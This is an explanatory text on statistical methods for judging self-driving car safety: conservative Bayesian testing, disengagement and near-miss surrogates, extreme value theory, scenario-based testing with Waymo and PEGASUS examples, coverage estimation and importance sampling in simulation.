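An assessor might be able to defend a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this limit", but can rarely defend a whole prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that filling in the rest of the distribution for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that nobody has justified. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that agrees with the defended statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

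In their main example, the assessor holds two beliefs before road testing:

- There is a 90% chance that the car meets its engineering goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate.
- The rate can't be below one death per quadrillion miles, because a tire or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

For a clean record, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the limit the assessor wants to claim, because a car slightly worse than the limit is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. If the prior instead put that 10% on a car a hundred times more dangerous than human drivers, about 700,000 clean miles would be enough to reach 95% confidence.

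With θ for the initial confidence, ε for the goal and p for the limit, the odds that the car is safe enough after n clean miles are

θ/(1 − θ) × exp((p − ε)n)

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1. They start at 9 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. The formula gives the following requirements for showing that a car is at least as safe as human drivers:

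| Initial confidence in the goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Each 64 million clean miles doubles the odds, whatever the starting point. The second premise therefore still holds, because the miles count in proportion and the prior only reduces how many are needed. In the 90% case, the prior supplies the initial 90% confidence, and the test raises it to 95%.

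The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many miles are driven without failure, because the assessor has stated no belief about how the 90% probability is spread below that goal. For machines with less demanding goals, the reduction in test miles is useful in practice. If an industrial vehicle has a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles and the assessor is 90% confident that it meets it, about 830 failure-free miles are enough to show that it fails less than once per 1,000 miles, whereas the classical test needs 3,000.

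### One death

A single death greatly increases the mileage that Zhao and colleagues' method requires. For the claim of matching human drivers, one death raises their requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, while the classical requirement rises from 275 million to 435 million. For the harder claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, their prior requires 3.88 billion miles after one death, compared with 1.15 billion for a flat prior.

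The jump is so large because the worst prior changes once someone has died. Its 90% probability moves from the goal down to the floor of one death per quadrillion miles, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death looks like strong evidence that the car is the dangerous kind. The answer therefore depends on a floor that nobody can measure. If the floor is one death per trillion miles instead, the requirement falls from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million.

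The floor is also hard to reconcile with the human benchmark. Zhao and colleagues justify the floor by mechanical failures, but the benchmark of 1.09 includes deaths in crashes that other drivers cause. In both known fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos, another vehicle hit the Waymo. A car that met the goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles would have had about one chance in 2,300 of being in two or more fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. An assessor who started out 90% confident in that goal would have to abandon it, or count only the deaths that the car causes and compare them with a human benchmark counted the same way.

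### Where the initial confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest building the car so that a simple safety system without machine learning can stop it safely when the learned driving software fails. Engineers know how to verify simple systems. The initial confidence could then come from the share of systems that passed similar verification in the past and turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Failure-free simulation could add to that confidence, as far as the simulation can be trusted.

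It is difficult to use past designs as evidence for a goal this strict. To be 95% confident that at least nine in ten such designs meet the goal, an assessor would need 29 past designs that all met it, and showing that each one did would take about 27.5 billion clean miles. In practice the 90% would have to rest largely on engineers' reasoning about the design, and a safe stop is not always a simple function. The Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023 while pulling over, normally a cautious maneuver.

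Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adopts their method for structured safety arguments, and also presents it as making testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

An earlier version of the same car is a more natural source of confidence. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. The new version needs about 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor's 90% confidence that the car would meet the goal applied only to the old version.

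Past a certain point, more clean miles on the old version increase the number of miles the new version needs. They make it more likely that the old version was exceptionally good, and therefore more likely that the new one is worse. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds a related effect when the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. An extremely long clean run could mean that the car is safe or that each success made the next one likely, as when a test keeps repeating the same easy situation. As the run gets longer, confidence in the car's safety eventually falls, although a few scattered failures can allow it to recover.

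### Disengagements

Disengagement counts are among the most widely reported figures about self-driving cars. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during testing, either because the car detects a problem or because the supervising driver decides to take over. Disengagements are far more common than crashes, and some are near misses.

The number of disengagements depends heavily on the driver, though. In a million miles, a test fleet might have 100 takeovers that prevented a crash and 900 that were just precautionary. If the company tells its drivers to wait a little longer, and the precautionary takeovers fall to 100, the disengagement rate drops by 80% with no change in the software. Drivers who have come to trust the car may also overlook real dangers, which lowers the count further whenever no harm results. A company that wants a low rate therefore has reason to change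 when its drivers take over instead of improving the car.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against extending a downward trend to the current software, because the forecast won't reflect a bad update until the next failure. Their paper *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* fits reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and recommends such forecasts for planning tests, not for judging safety.

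In 2026, California stopped requiring companies to report every disengagement. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a takeover only when a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, they must also report mileage, immobilized vehicles and hard braking.

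### From close calls to crashes

Hard braking is a surrogate event, a frequent event that stands in for a rarer and worse one. To measure how close a close call was, traffic researchers often use the time to collision:

time to collision = gap between the vehicles / speed at which the gap is closing

A car 20 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of two seconds. At crossings, researchers may instead measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and the next one reaching it. Each measure misses some dangerous situations. For example, a car following one meter behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision.

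Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of floods worse than any on record, offers a way to get from near misses to crashes. The analyst finds the shortest time to collision in each near miss, fits a curve to the most extreme values, and extends the curve to zero, where the vehicles touch. In the version called peaks over threshold, only times below a cut-off of d seconds count. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses this version on simulated traffic. The chance that a near miss becomes a crash is

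(1 + γd/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ describes how spread out the times are, and γ describes the shape of the tail. When γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−d/σ). When γ is negative, the tail ends, possibly before it reaches a crash.

The saving could be enormous, because a fleet might record a thousand near misses before its first crash. But the shape of the tail matters a great deal. With 1,000 near misses under one second and σ at 0.2 seconds, the formula predicts:

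| γ | Expected crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 17 |

### A prediction that failed

In *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud tested the method on a study that had put cameras and radar in 100 cars for about a year. The roughly 250 drivers had 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes. The instrumented car hit the vehicle ahead in 14 of the crashes and nearly hit it in 384 of the near-crashes. Only 29 of those near-crashes had radar data good enough to calculate the time to collision.

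Jonasson and colleagues used a version of the method in which d marks the location of the fitted curve instead of a cut-off. They estimated d at 1.21 seconds, σ at 0.21 and γ at −0.096. With these values, the formula gives each event about one chance in 4,400 of being a crash, or 0.09 expected crashes over all 398 events. Their 95% interval ran from 0.07 to 0.09. The drivers actually had 14 crashes.

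The crashes and near-crashes were different kinds of events. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while the near-crashes with usable data happened at higher speeds. The study counted any contact at any speed as a crash, including a bump in a traffic jam. A driver creeping forward in a jam can hit the car ahead without anything like an emergency stop at speed, so data on emergency stops would not predict how often that happens.

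Jonasson and colleagues also describe two applications that had better results. On a 2.3-mile stretch of highway, researchers recorded how close 43 drivers came to leaving the road in 117 passes. The method predicted 12 road departures a year, and an average of 1.8 ended in a crash. That is plausible if most cars that leave the road don't hit anything, but it isn't a strict test. At intersections in Lafayette, Indiana, researchers watched crossing traffic for eight hours and compared their predictions with four years of right-angle collisions. Jonasson and colleagues saw tentative support for the method in that comparison, although the estimate for one intersection, 387 collisions, was so high that it was left off the chart.

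The method may work well for one type of crash and a suitable measure. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) applied it to a field test of 250,000 kilometers and found its estimates for rear-end collisions reasonable compared with crash statistics. However, *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017) showed that the choice of measure strongly affects the result. Without crashes to check against, an assessor can't easily tell which measure is right.

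### Whether minor and severe events share causes

The argument for using near misses is that they often differ from crashes only in luck or timing. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) argues that the same braking by the car in front that leads to a near-crash would lead to a rear-end crash if the driver behind reacted more slowly. Human reaction times vary continuously, so outcomes range continuously from close calls to crashes. That is less true of a driverless car that fails to recognize an obstacle, because it may hit the obstacle without ever having had a close call with one like it.

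Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, cite two tests for a surrogate for crashes. It should have similar causes to crashes, and its frequency should correlate strongly with theirs. They applied the second test to human drivers by comparing hard braking with ten years of police-reported crashes on individual stretches of road in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches as crashes did, and in both states roads with more hard braking had more crashes.

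The size of the effect differed greatly, though, with coefficients of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model used natural logarithms, a road with ten times as much hard braking would have about 70% more crashes in Virginia but only 5% more in California. Hard braking can help a highway department find dangerous roads, but a regulator couldn't use either coefficient to convert a driverless fleet's hard braking into a crash rate. A car that notices danger early and brakes firmly might even record more hard braking than one that doesn't notice it.

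Severe crashes also happen in different places from minor ones. In the crash records for 2017 to 2025 that *CHOIR* (2026) analyzes, the average speed limit was 44.6 miles per hour for crashes without injuries and 55.5 for fatal ones. Of the crashes without injuries, 26% were rural and 0.2% involved motorcycle drivers, compared with 57% and 19.6% of the fatal ones. Near misses on slow city streets provide little evidence about such crashes. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), which models injuries in crashes of automated vehicles, also finds that different factors separate different levels of severity. Being stopped or parked was associated with no injury, while turning or driving straight ahead mattered more for minor injuries.

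Waymo's record provides a direct check on whether the human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes applies to its cars. By the benchmarks that Waymo uses, about one in 18 injury crashes among human drivers is serious. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about 10 serious ones, but its cars had three. The chance of three or fewer when 10 are expected is about 1%. Estimating serious crashes from the human ratio would therefore have made the cars look more dangerous than they were.

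For deaths, the error seems to go the other way. The human benchmarks imply about one fatal crash for every ten serious ones, so we would expect 0.3 fatal crashes among three serious ones, but at least two of the three were fatal. The counts are very small and the benchmarks come from different sources, but the comparison does not support assuming a fixed ratio.

A change in the types of crashes probably explains part of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a crash type whose rate falls by a larger percentage than the overall crash rate becomes a smaller share of the remaining crashes. This applies to Waymo's intersection collisions, which can be severe.

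### Predictions from automated vehicles' own data

Recent studies apply these methods to data from automated vehicles' sensors. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues (2025) combined such data with extreme value models to estimate crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They extended the work to whole corridors in 2026. These studies use the automated car mainly as a moving sensor to estimate how dangerous a road is, so they don't give the car's own failure rate.

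Checking the predictions is the hardest part. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies the same kind of model to Waymo's sensor data, but the researchers had no record of crashes in the area to compare it with. Instead, they set aside part of the data and checked whether the model predicted the near misses in it. The model predicted too few mild near misses and too many severe ones. Crashes are more extreme than even the most severe near misses, so the error could be even larger for them.

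*Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) uses 500 scenarios recorded by Waymo to test a model built from human crash data. The average crash probability was 7.2% for safe driving, 54.0% for near misses and 92.0% for collisions. The ranking is correct, but estimating a failure rate also requires correct probabilities, which the ranking doesn't establish. In the 100-car study, only about one in ten of the recorded crashes and near-crashes was a crash, so 54% would be far too high as the chance that such an event ends in a crash.

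The last step, from a crash to an injury, is better supported. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses curves, fitted to accident data, that give the probability of injury for a given change in speed. If a collision carries a 5% risk of injury for someone in one car and 8% for someone in the other, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or 12.6%. The human body responds to an impact in the same way whoever was driving, so these curves should also apply to driverless cars, as long as the calculation allows for empty seats. They don't help estimate how often collisions will happen.

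Near misses are more useful for finding faults than for measuring rates. No road worker had been hit when California barred Waymo from its freeways. The state acted because Waymo's cars had entered construction zones and because, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports, one car had apparently tried to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break. Officials could decide to stop the cars without knowing how often such incidents lead to a death.

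## Scenario-based testing and the question of coverage

Most miles in a road test are uneventful. If a car encounters drivers running red lights twice per million miles, it has to travel 500 million miles to encounter a thousand of them. Scenario-based testing lets a tester stage all thousand encounters in simulation or on a closed track. A scenario is a described traffic situation with parameters, such as speeds and distances, that the tester can vary.

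The German research project PEGASUS, which helped to establish scenario-based testing, started from much the same arithmetic as RAND. Steininger (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough*, a presentation from the testing company TÜV SÜD, puts the average distance between fatal highway crashes at 614 million kilometers. Showing that an automated car halves the risk would take 6.14 billion kilometers. Over that distance, human drivers would have ten fatal crashes on average and the safer car five, so the car would have only about an even chance of passing the exact Poisson test. The 17 project partners, including Audi, BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, looked for a way to avoid driving that far. They had 42 months and 34.5 million euros, of which the federal economics ministry paid 16.3 million, according to the German highway research institute BASt.

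### From a description to a test

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, separate three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, so that experts can discuss its hazards. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range so that anyone can repeat the test. Here is a car cutting in, with ranges chosen for illustration:

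| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a highway, a slower car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated car and brakes |
| Logical | Automated car at 80 to 130 km/h; other car 0 to 40 km/h slower; gap of 5 to 50 meters; braking at 0 to 8 m/s² |
| Concrete | Automated car at 108 km/h; other car 18 km/h slower; gap of 20 meters; braking at 4 m/s² |

Suppose the automated car reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². In the concrete scenario above, it comes within 11 meters of the other car but doesn't hit it. If the other car brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 4, the automated car runs into it while going about 22 km/h faster. It would have needed a starting gap of 27 meters to avoid the crash.

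A tester who tried only those two braking rates would know that the limit lies between them. But when a system passes at two values, it can still fail at a value in between. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) raises this as a general difficulty with sampling concrete scenarios. Braking distances change smoothly, so the risk of missing such a failure is small in this example. It is larger for a camera system that might fail to detect a white truck at one sun angle.

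Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With speeds and gaps in steps of five and braking in steps of one, the cut-in has 11 × 9 × 10 × 9 = 8,910 concrete versions. Steininger's example, a car approaching a traffic jam in the rain, has ten parameters, including lane width, curve radius and the size of the raindrops. Ten values for each would make 10 billion versions. Running them all at one simulation per second would take 317 years, or about four months on a thousand computers, for one logical scenario and one version of the software.

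Testers therefore choose representative cases. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car pulling out of a driveway, where the number of lanes hardly matters but parked cars that block the view matter a great deal. Another shortcut is to cover every pair of parameter values at least once, which takes only about 120 tests for ten parameters with ten values each. These tests would catch a failure caused by heavy rain on a tight curve, but could miss one that also requires a narrow lane.

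### Where scenarios come from

Experts can build a first list of scenarios by combining types of road user, maneuver and road layout, and striking out combinations that can't lead to a conflict. They can then check crash records to see whether the list includes the situations in which people get hurt, though police reports contain little about the seconds before impact. Studies with cameras in volunteers' cars provide some of that missing detail.

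Driving data show how conditions differ from place to place. When Waymo prepared to expand from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, it started from its list of scenarios for Chandler and dropped those that wouldn't arise in the new areas, such as those at roundabouts. Its recordings showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas as in Chandler. Encountering a crowd of more than 20 people within ten seconds was 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. Waymo added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path or jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

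In an adversarial search, a program uses the car's results so far to choose the next test, moving toward values at which the car nearly fails. For the cut-in, it would soon concentrate on short gaps and hard braking. PEGASUS used simulation partly this way, to look for worst cases and map the edges of unsafe regions. The search finds failures efficiently, but the number it finds doesn't indicate how often the car would fail on the road, because the program favors tests the car is likely to fail.

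### From test results to a failure rate

To turn scenario results into a failure rate, the tester has to know how often each situation occurs. The estimate is a sum:

failure rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ + uq

Here f is how often a listed scenario occurs per million miles, and p is the chance that the car fails in it. The last term is the remainder, with u for how often the car meets situations that aren't on the list and q for its chance of failing in them. Some invented numbers show how the sum works:

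| Situation | Occurrences per million miles | Chance of a serious crash | Serious crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Driver running a red light | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car | 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.002 |
| Anything not on the list | 1 | 1 in 20 | 0.05 |

The three listed scenarios add up to 0.005 serious crashes per million miles, half the rate in Waymo's record through June 2026. Unlisted scenarios add another 0.05, so eliminating every crash in the listed ones would reduce the total by only 9%.

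The listed terms need evidence too. By the rule of three, showing that the car crashes in fewer than one cut-in per 100,000 takes 300,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash, assuming that the simulation is accurate. The frequencies still have to be measured on the road. Measuring one to within 20% takes 96 sightings, or 48 million miles for a situation that occurs twice per million miles. This is far less driving than a direct test of the death rate requires, and any car with suitable sensors can collect the data, whatever software it runs.

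*Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts the distance that a road test would require into an equivalent number of scenarios. It also stresses that everyone involved has to accept the rule for deciding how many scenarios are enough.

### What coverage means

A claim that tests "cover" the driving task can mean several things. Parameter coverage is the share of a logical scenario's parameter ranges that the tests have sampled. Type coverage is the share of all kinds of situation that the scenario list includes. Exposure coverage weights each situation by how often the car will meet it, so it is the one that matters for the failure rate.

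High parameter coverage can be misleading even for a single scenario. Suppose one car fails in 10% of the 8,910 test cut-ins, and those failures all involve extreme parameter combinations that make up 0.1% of real cut-ins. Another car fails in 1% of the test cut-ins, but those combinations make up 2% of real cut-ins. The second car fails a tenth as often as the first in the test but twenty times as often on the road.

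Type coverage is harder to establish because nobody has a complete list to compare with. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* that one can always find a new type of scenario in the real world. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, found that practitioners keep enlarging their scenario collections but did not report an established method for deciding when a collection is complete or realistic enough.

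### Estimating what is missing

A tester can still estimate how much is missing, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Sort the recorded events into types, and count the types that appear exactly once. Then

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen once / total events

To see why, we can remove one event from the record at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its type will be new only if that type appeared exactly once in the full record.

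Suppose a fleet records 10,000 conflicts in 10 million miles, and they fall into 400 types, 120 of which have appeared only once. About 1.2% of future conflicts should then be of a type not yet recorded. At 1,000 conflicts per million miles, the fleet should have about 12 conflicts of unrecorded types every million miles. If one in a hundred of those ends in a serious crash, the unrecorded types alone contribute 0.12 serious crashes per million miles, more than half the human rate of 0.21.

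The estimate also works when risk has a heavy tail. Car B, the imaginary car with 10,000 rare hazards, would meet a hazard about 100 times in 10 million miles, and about 99 of those hazards would appear only once. The formula gives an unseen share of 99%, which is correct.

However, the estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts the events. Merging the 400 types into 40 broad ones might leave none that had appeared only once, and the estimate would fall to zero although nothing about the road had changed. The categories have to be narrow enough that passing one test of a type is good evidence that the system can handle the rest of that type. Even with well-chosen categories, an estimate of zero is too optimistic, because a type that accounts for 3 in 10,000 conflicts would have a 5% chance of staying out of the record.

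The formula also assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones and occur independently. A move to a new city breaks the first assumption. The second fails when one cause produces several events, as with the seven times Waymo's cars entered construction zones on May 18, 2026. Counting those entries separately would make that type of event look familiar when it might have occurred on only one day.

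Some events never enter the record. If the software that flags conflicts can't recognize a certain obstacle, it may not flag a close call with it. The formula also estimates only how often new situations will occur (u in the sum), not how dangerous they are (q). Engineers have never prepared the car for these situations, so it could be much more likely to fail in them than in the situations they have tested.

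### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, describe the tests the company ran before it started driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests used more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve. Pedestrians and cyclists feature in 48% of them and other vehicles in the rest. Waymo recorded many of the situations on a test track, with mannequins where people would be in danger, then ran each new software version through them in simulation.

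The benchmark is a computer model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. No real driver is always so attentive. The model tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo counts only the best outcome, whereas a person would have to choose one. The car met the standard, which required it to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and likely serious injuries. It had to do so within each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall, so that good results in one group couldn't hide bad ones in another.

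That result isn't a crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues state that they did not aim to estimate one. The scenarios come with no estimate of how often each occurs, and Waymo concentrated on cases that separate better drivers from worse ones, adding few in which the model would easily avoid a crash or could never avoid one.

The collision counts need interpretation even when used as a score. One new release had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than its predecessor. The older software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrians. The new release braked earlier and harder, which is more cautious but changed the timing and led to more contacts. It still met the standard, and Waymo approved it without further tests.

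Waymo also checked its list against 419 events from road testing in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided after another road user did something surprising. The list did not cover 106 of them (25%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 30%). In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking spot or driveway in a way that the list hadn't included.

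Waymo then added scenarios for the missing cases. The Good-Turing estimate of how much was still missing depends on how many of the 106 cases were each the only one of its type. If the 46 parking and driveway cases formed one type and the other 60 were all different, the estimate would be 60 out of 419, or 14%. If the 60 fell into a few types that had each occurred several times, the estimate would be close to zero.

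These tests also leave out conflicts that the car itself starts. Waymo's later trouble with school buses, floodwater and closed freeway lanes began with its own cars' decisions, so a test of how the car responds to other people's unexpected actions would not have been designed to detect it. Waymo uses other methods for such faults, including hazard analysis and running new software on recorded drives.

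### Replaying fatal crashes

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used real crashes to test both roles. They identified all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017 and excluded those that lacked adequate records, happened on unsuitable roads or involved no ordinary passenger vehicle to replace, which left 72. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know who would use its work or why, reconstructed how the vehicles had moved.

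The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. They timed its approach so that the two parties would still collide if neither reacted, and assumed the other party would do nothing to avoid the crash. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

| Role that Waymo's software took | Cases | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver whose unexpected action began the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
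| Driver who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind, much as in Waymo's two known fatal crashes since then.

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Many of the original drivers had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned across traffic without enough room. Software that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids such crashes almost automatically. The 52 successes would put the failure rate of Waymo's software below 5.6% if these were a random sample of the situations in which it might cause a crash, but they are situations in which humans caused one. The software may make mistakes in situations that people handle without difficulty, and those situations don't appear in a file of human crashes.

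A test set of fatal crashes also makes almost any replacement driver look good, because every original driver in it was in a fatal crash. Many ordinary drivers would have avoided the same crashes on a better day. To account for this, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested their attentive-driver model in the 16 responder cases that had required emergency action. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The software's advantage over a good driver is much smaller than its advantage over the original drivers, and 16 cases are too few to measure it well.

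The reconstructions also mostly leave out surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the car's view, and the simulated sensors performed at their average level, never below it. In 20 of the 32 responder cases where Waymo's software avoided a collision, it didn't need an emergency maneuver. Careful driving may explain this, but Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the reconstructed paths could also explain it.

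### What a pass certifies

PEGASUS combined three kinds of test for an automated highway driving system. Simulation covers all the logical scenarios, proving-ground tests check selected ones, and ordinary road driving reveals unexpected situations to add to the scenario database. A car can pass without meeting every criterion. In one of Steininger's sample cases, the car fails two of four assessment stages but passes overall because the stages count differently toward the result.

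Steininger closes the presentation by admitting that nobody can give valid statistical proof of the required safety before a system goes on the market. The project had not found a substitute for the 6.14 billion kilometers, but it had produced a systematic way to test and recommended that cars continue to be monitored after release.

The international standard ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, followed in November 2022. Japan drew it up, according to *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), a release from the country's industry ministry, METI. The standard applies only to limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover the city streets where most driverless taxis work.

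The standard lets developers set their goal in either of two ways. They can limit how often a dangerous event may happen, for example by requiring that it not occur in a stated number of test hours. The rule of three gives the number of hours this failure-free test needs. Or they can require the car to prevent any crash that a competent and careful human driver would prevent. Passing the second kind of test shows that the car did well enough in the chosen scenarios, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate.

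A developer may also depart from any requirement in the standard by explaining why the objective is still met. The scenario analysis deliberately ignores the weaknesses of a particular design, such as a learned model that misclassifies objects. The results can therefore be reused across different cars, which helps regulators, but developers must look for those weaknesses separately, using other standards.

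### Training to the test

Developers who know the scenarios in advance can tune the car until it passes them, even without intending to cheat. Waymo, for example, also uses its list of scenarios to check individual software changes during development. Scanlon and colleagues warn that judging the system by the Chandler crashes alone would risk fitting its design to them.

Suppose a car fails 130 of 13,000 listed scenarios, or 1%. Engineers repair every failure, but most repairs work only for the exact case tested, so the failure rate on new scenarios of the same kinds falls only to 0.8%. The car now passes all 13,000 listed scenarios. Applying the rule of three to those runs would put its failure rate below 0.023%, about 35 times lower than the actual rate. The calculation is invalid because the engineers used the same runs to decide when the software was finished.

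A few hundred new scenarios can expose the problem. A car with a failure rate of 0.8% has a 91% chance of failing at least one of 300. An examiner could publish the logical scenarios and draw the concrete values on the day of the test, although developers would still know which types of scenario to expect. Road driving provides new types, as it did in Waymo's check of 419 events.

There is also a good argument for keeping a fixed list. Kusano and colleagues point out that successive releases are hard to compare if the tests change between them. But a scenario that is hard for one car may be easy for another that, for instance, leaves a longer gap and so never gets into the conflict. For this reason, Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that testers must derive new cases for each new system, and that replaying recorded drives is generally no better than testing at random.

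Fresh scenarios also get used up, because the 300 join the known list once engineers have seen and repaired the failures. An examiner who wanted to run the same check on ten successive releases would need 3,000 fresh scenarios and would have to keep each set secret until its test was over.

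## Simulation, rare-event sampling and the sim-to-real gap

A simulator can generate new scenarios indefinitely and run them without endangering anyone. Waymo (2026) reports in *The Waymo World Model* that its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, far more than its 271.3 million publicly reported driverless miles. If simulated miles counted as real ones, exposure before release would be almost unlimited, and the third premise of the argument against relying on tests would fail.

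Simulation is limited by computation and by accuracy. Rarer failures take more computation to measure, although rare-event sampling has greatly reduced the amount needed. Accuracy is the harder limit, because even a precisely measured failure rate in simulation may differ from the rate on the road. The difference between a system's behavior in simulation and in the physical world is called the sim-to-real gap.

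### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest method, naive Monte Carlo simulation, draws traffic situations as often as they occur on the road, runs the software in each one and counts the failures. If each run fails with a small probability p, then N runs produce about pN failures, give or take √(pN). The relative error, meaning the typical error as a share of the true value, is therefore

relative error ≈ 1/√(pN)

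Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 simulated failures, however rare they are. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs. At one run per second, they would take about three years on one computer or 28 hours on a thousand. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that an error of 1% takes 10 million runs even for a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs.

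A company with a thousand computers could therefore measure a one-in-a-million failure rate by brute force. For a one-in-a-billion rate, the same computers would need three years, and the company would have to start again with each new version of the software.

### Importance sampling

Almost all of those runs are uneventful. Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then reweights the results to recover the true rate. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) gives the standard derivation. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Let I(x) be 1 if the software fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. Then

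failure probability = Σ p(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x)

The first sum is the share of situations that end in failure when situations occur as often as they do on the road. The second is an average over the situations the simulator generates, with each failure multiplied by the weight p(x)/q(x). A situation that the simulator generates 500 times as often as it occurs on the road gets a weight of 1/500, which corrects for the oversampling.

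Suppose a car crashes if and only if the vehicle ahead brakes hard on ice. If hard braking and ice occur independently, each in one run in 1,000, the car crashes in one run in a million.

| What the simulator generates | Crashes per run | Weight of each crash | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking and ice as often as in real traffic | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 million |
| Hard braking in half of all runs | 1 in 2,000 | 0.002 | 200,000 |
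| Hard braking and ice each in half of all runs | 1 in 4 | 0.000004 | 300 |

In the middle row, 200,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Each counts as 0.002 of a crash, for a total of 0.2 crashes in 200,000 runs, or one crash per million runs.

The weights are only as accurate as the frequencies used to compute them. If ice actually occurs in one run in 500, the true crash probability is twice the estimate, and the 300 runs in the last row would not reveal the error. Someone still has to measure those frequencies on the road, as in scenario-based testing.

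### Searching for failures

The example was easy because the tester already knew what made the car crash. In theory, the best simulator would generate only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Every failure would then carry the same weight, equal to the failure probability, so a single run would give that probability exactly. Building such a simulator would require knowing the failure probability in advance, but a search can approximate the simulator step by step.

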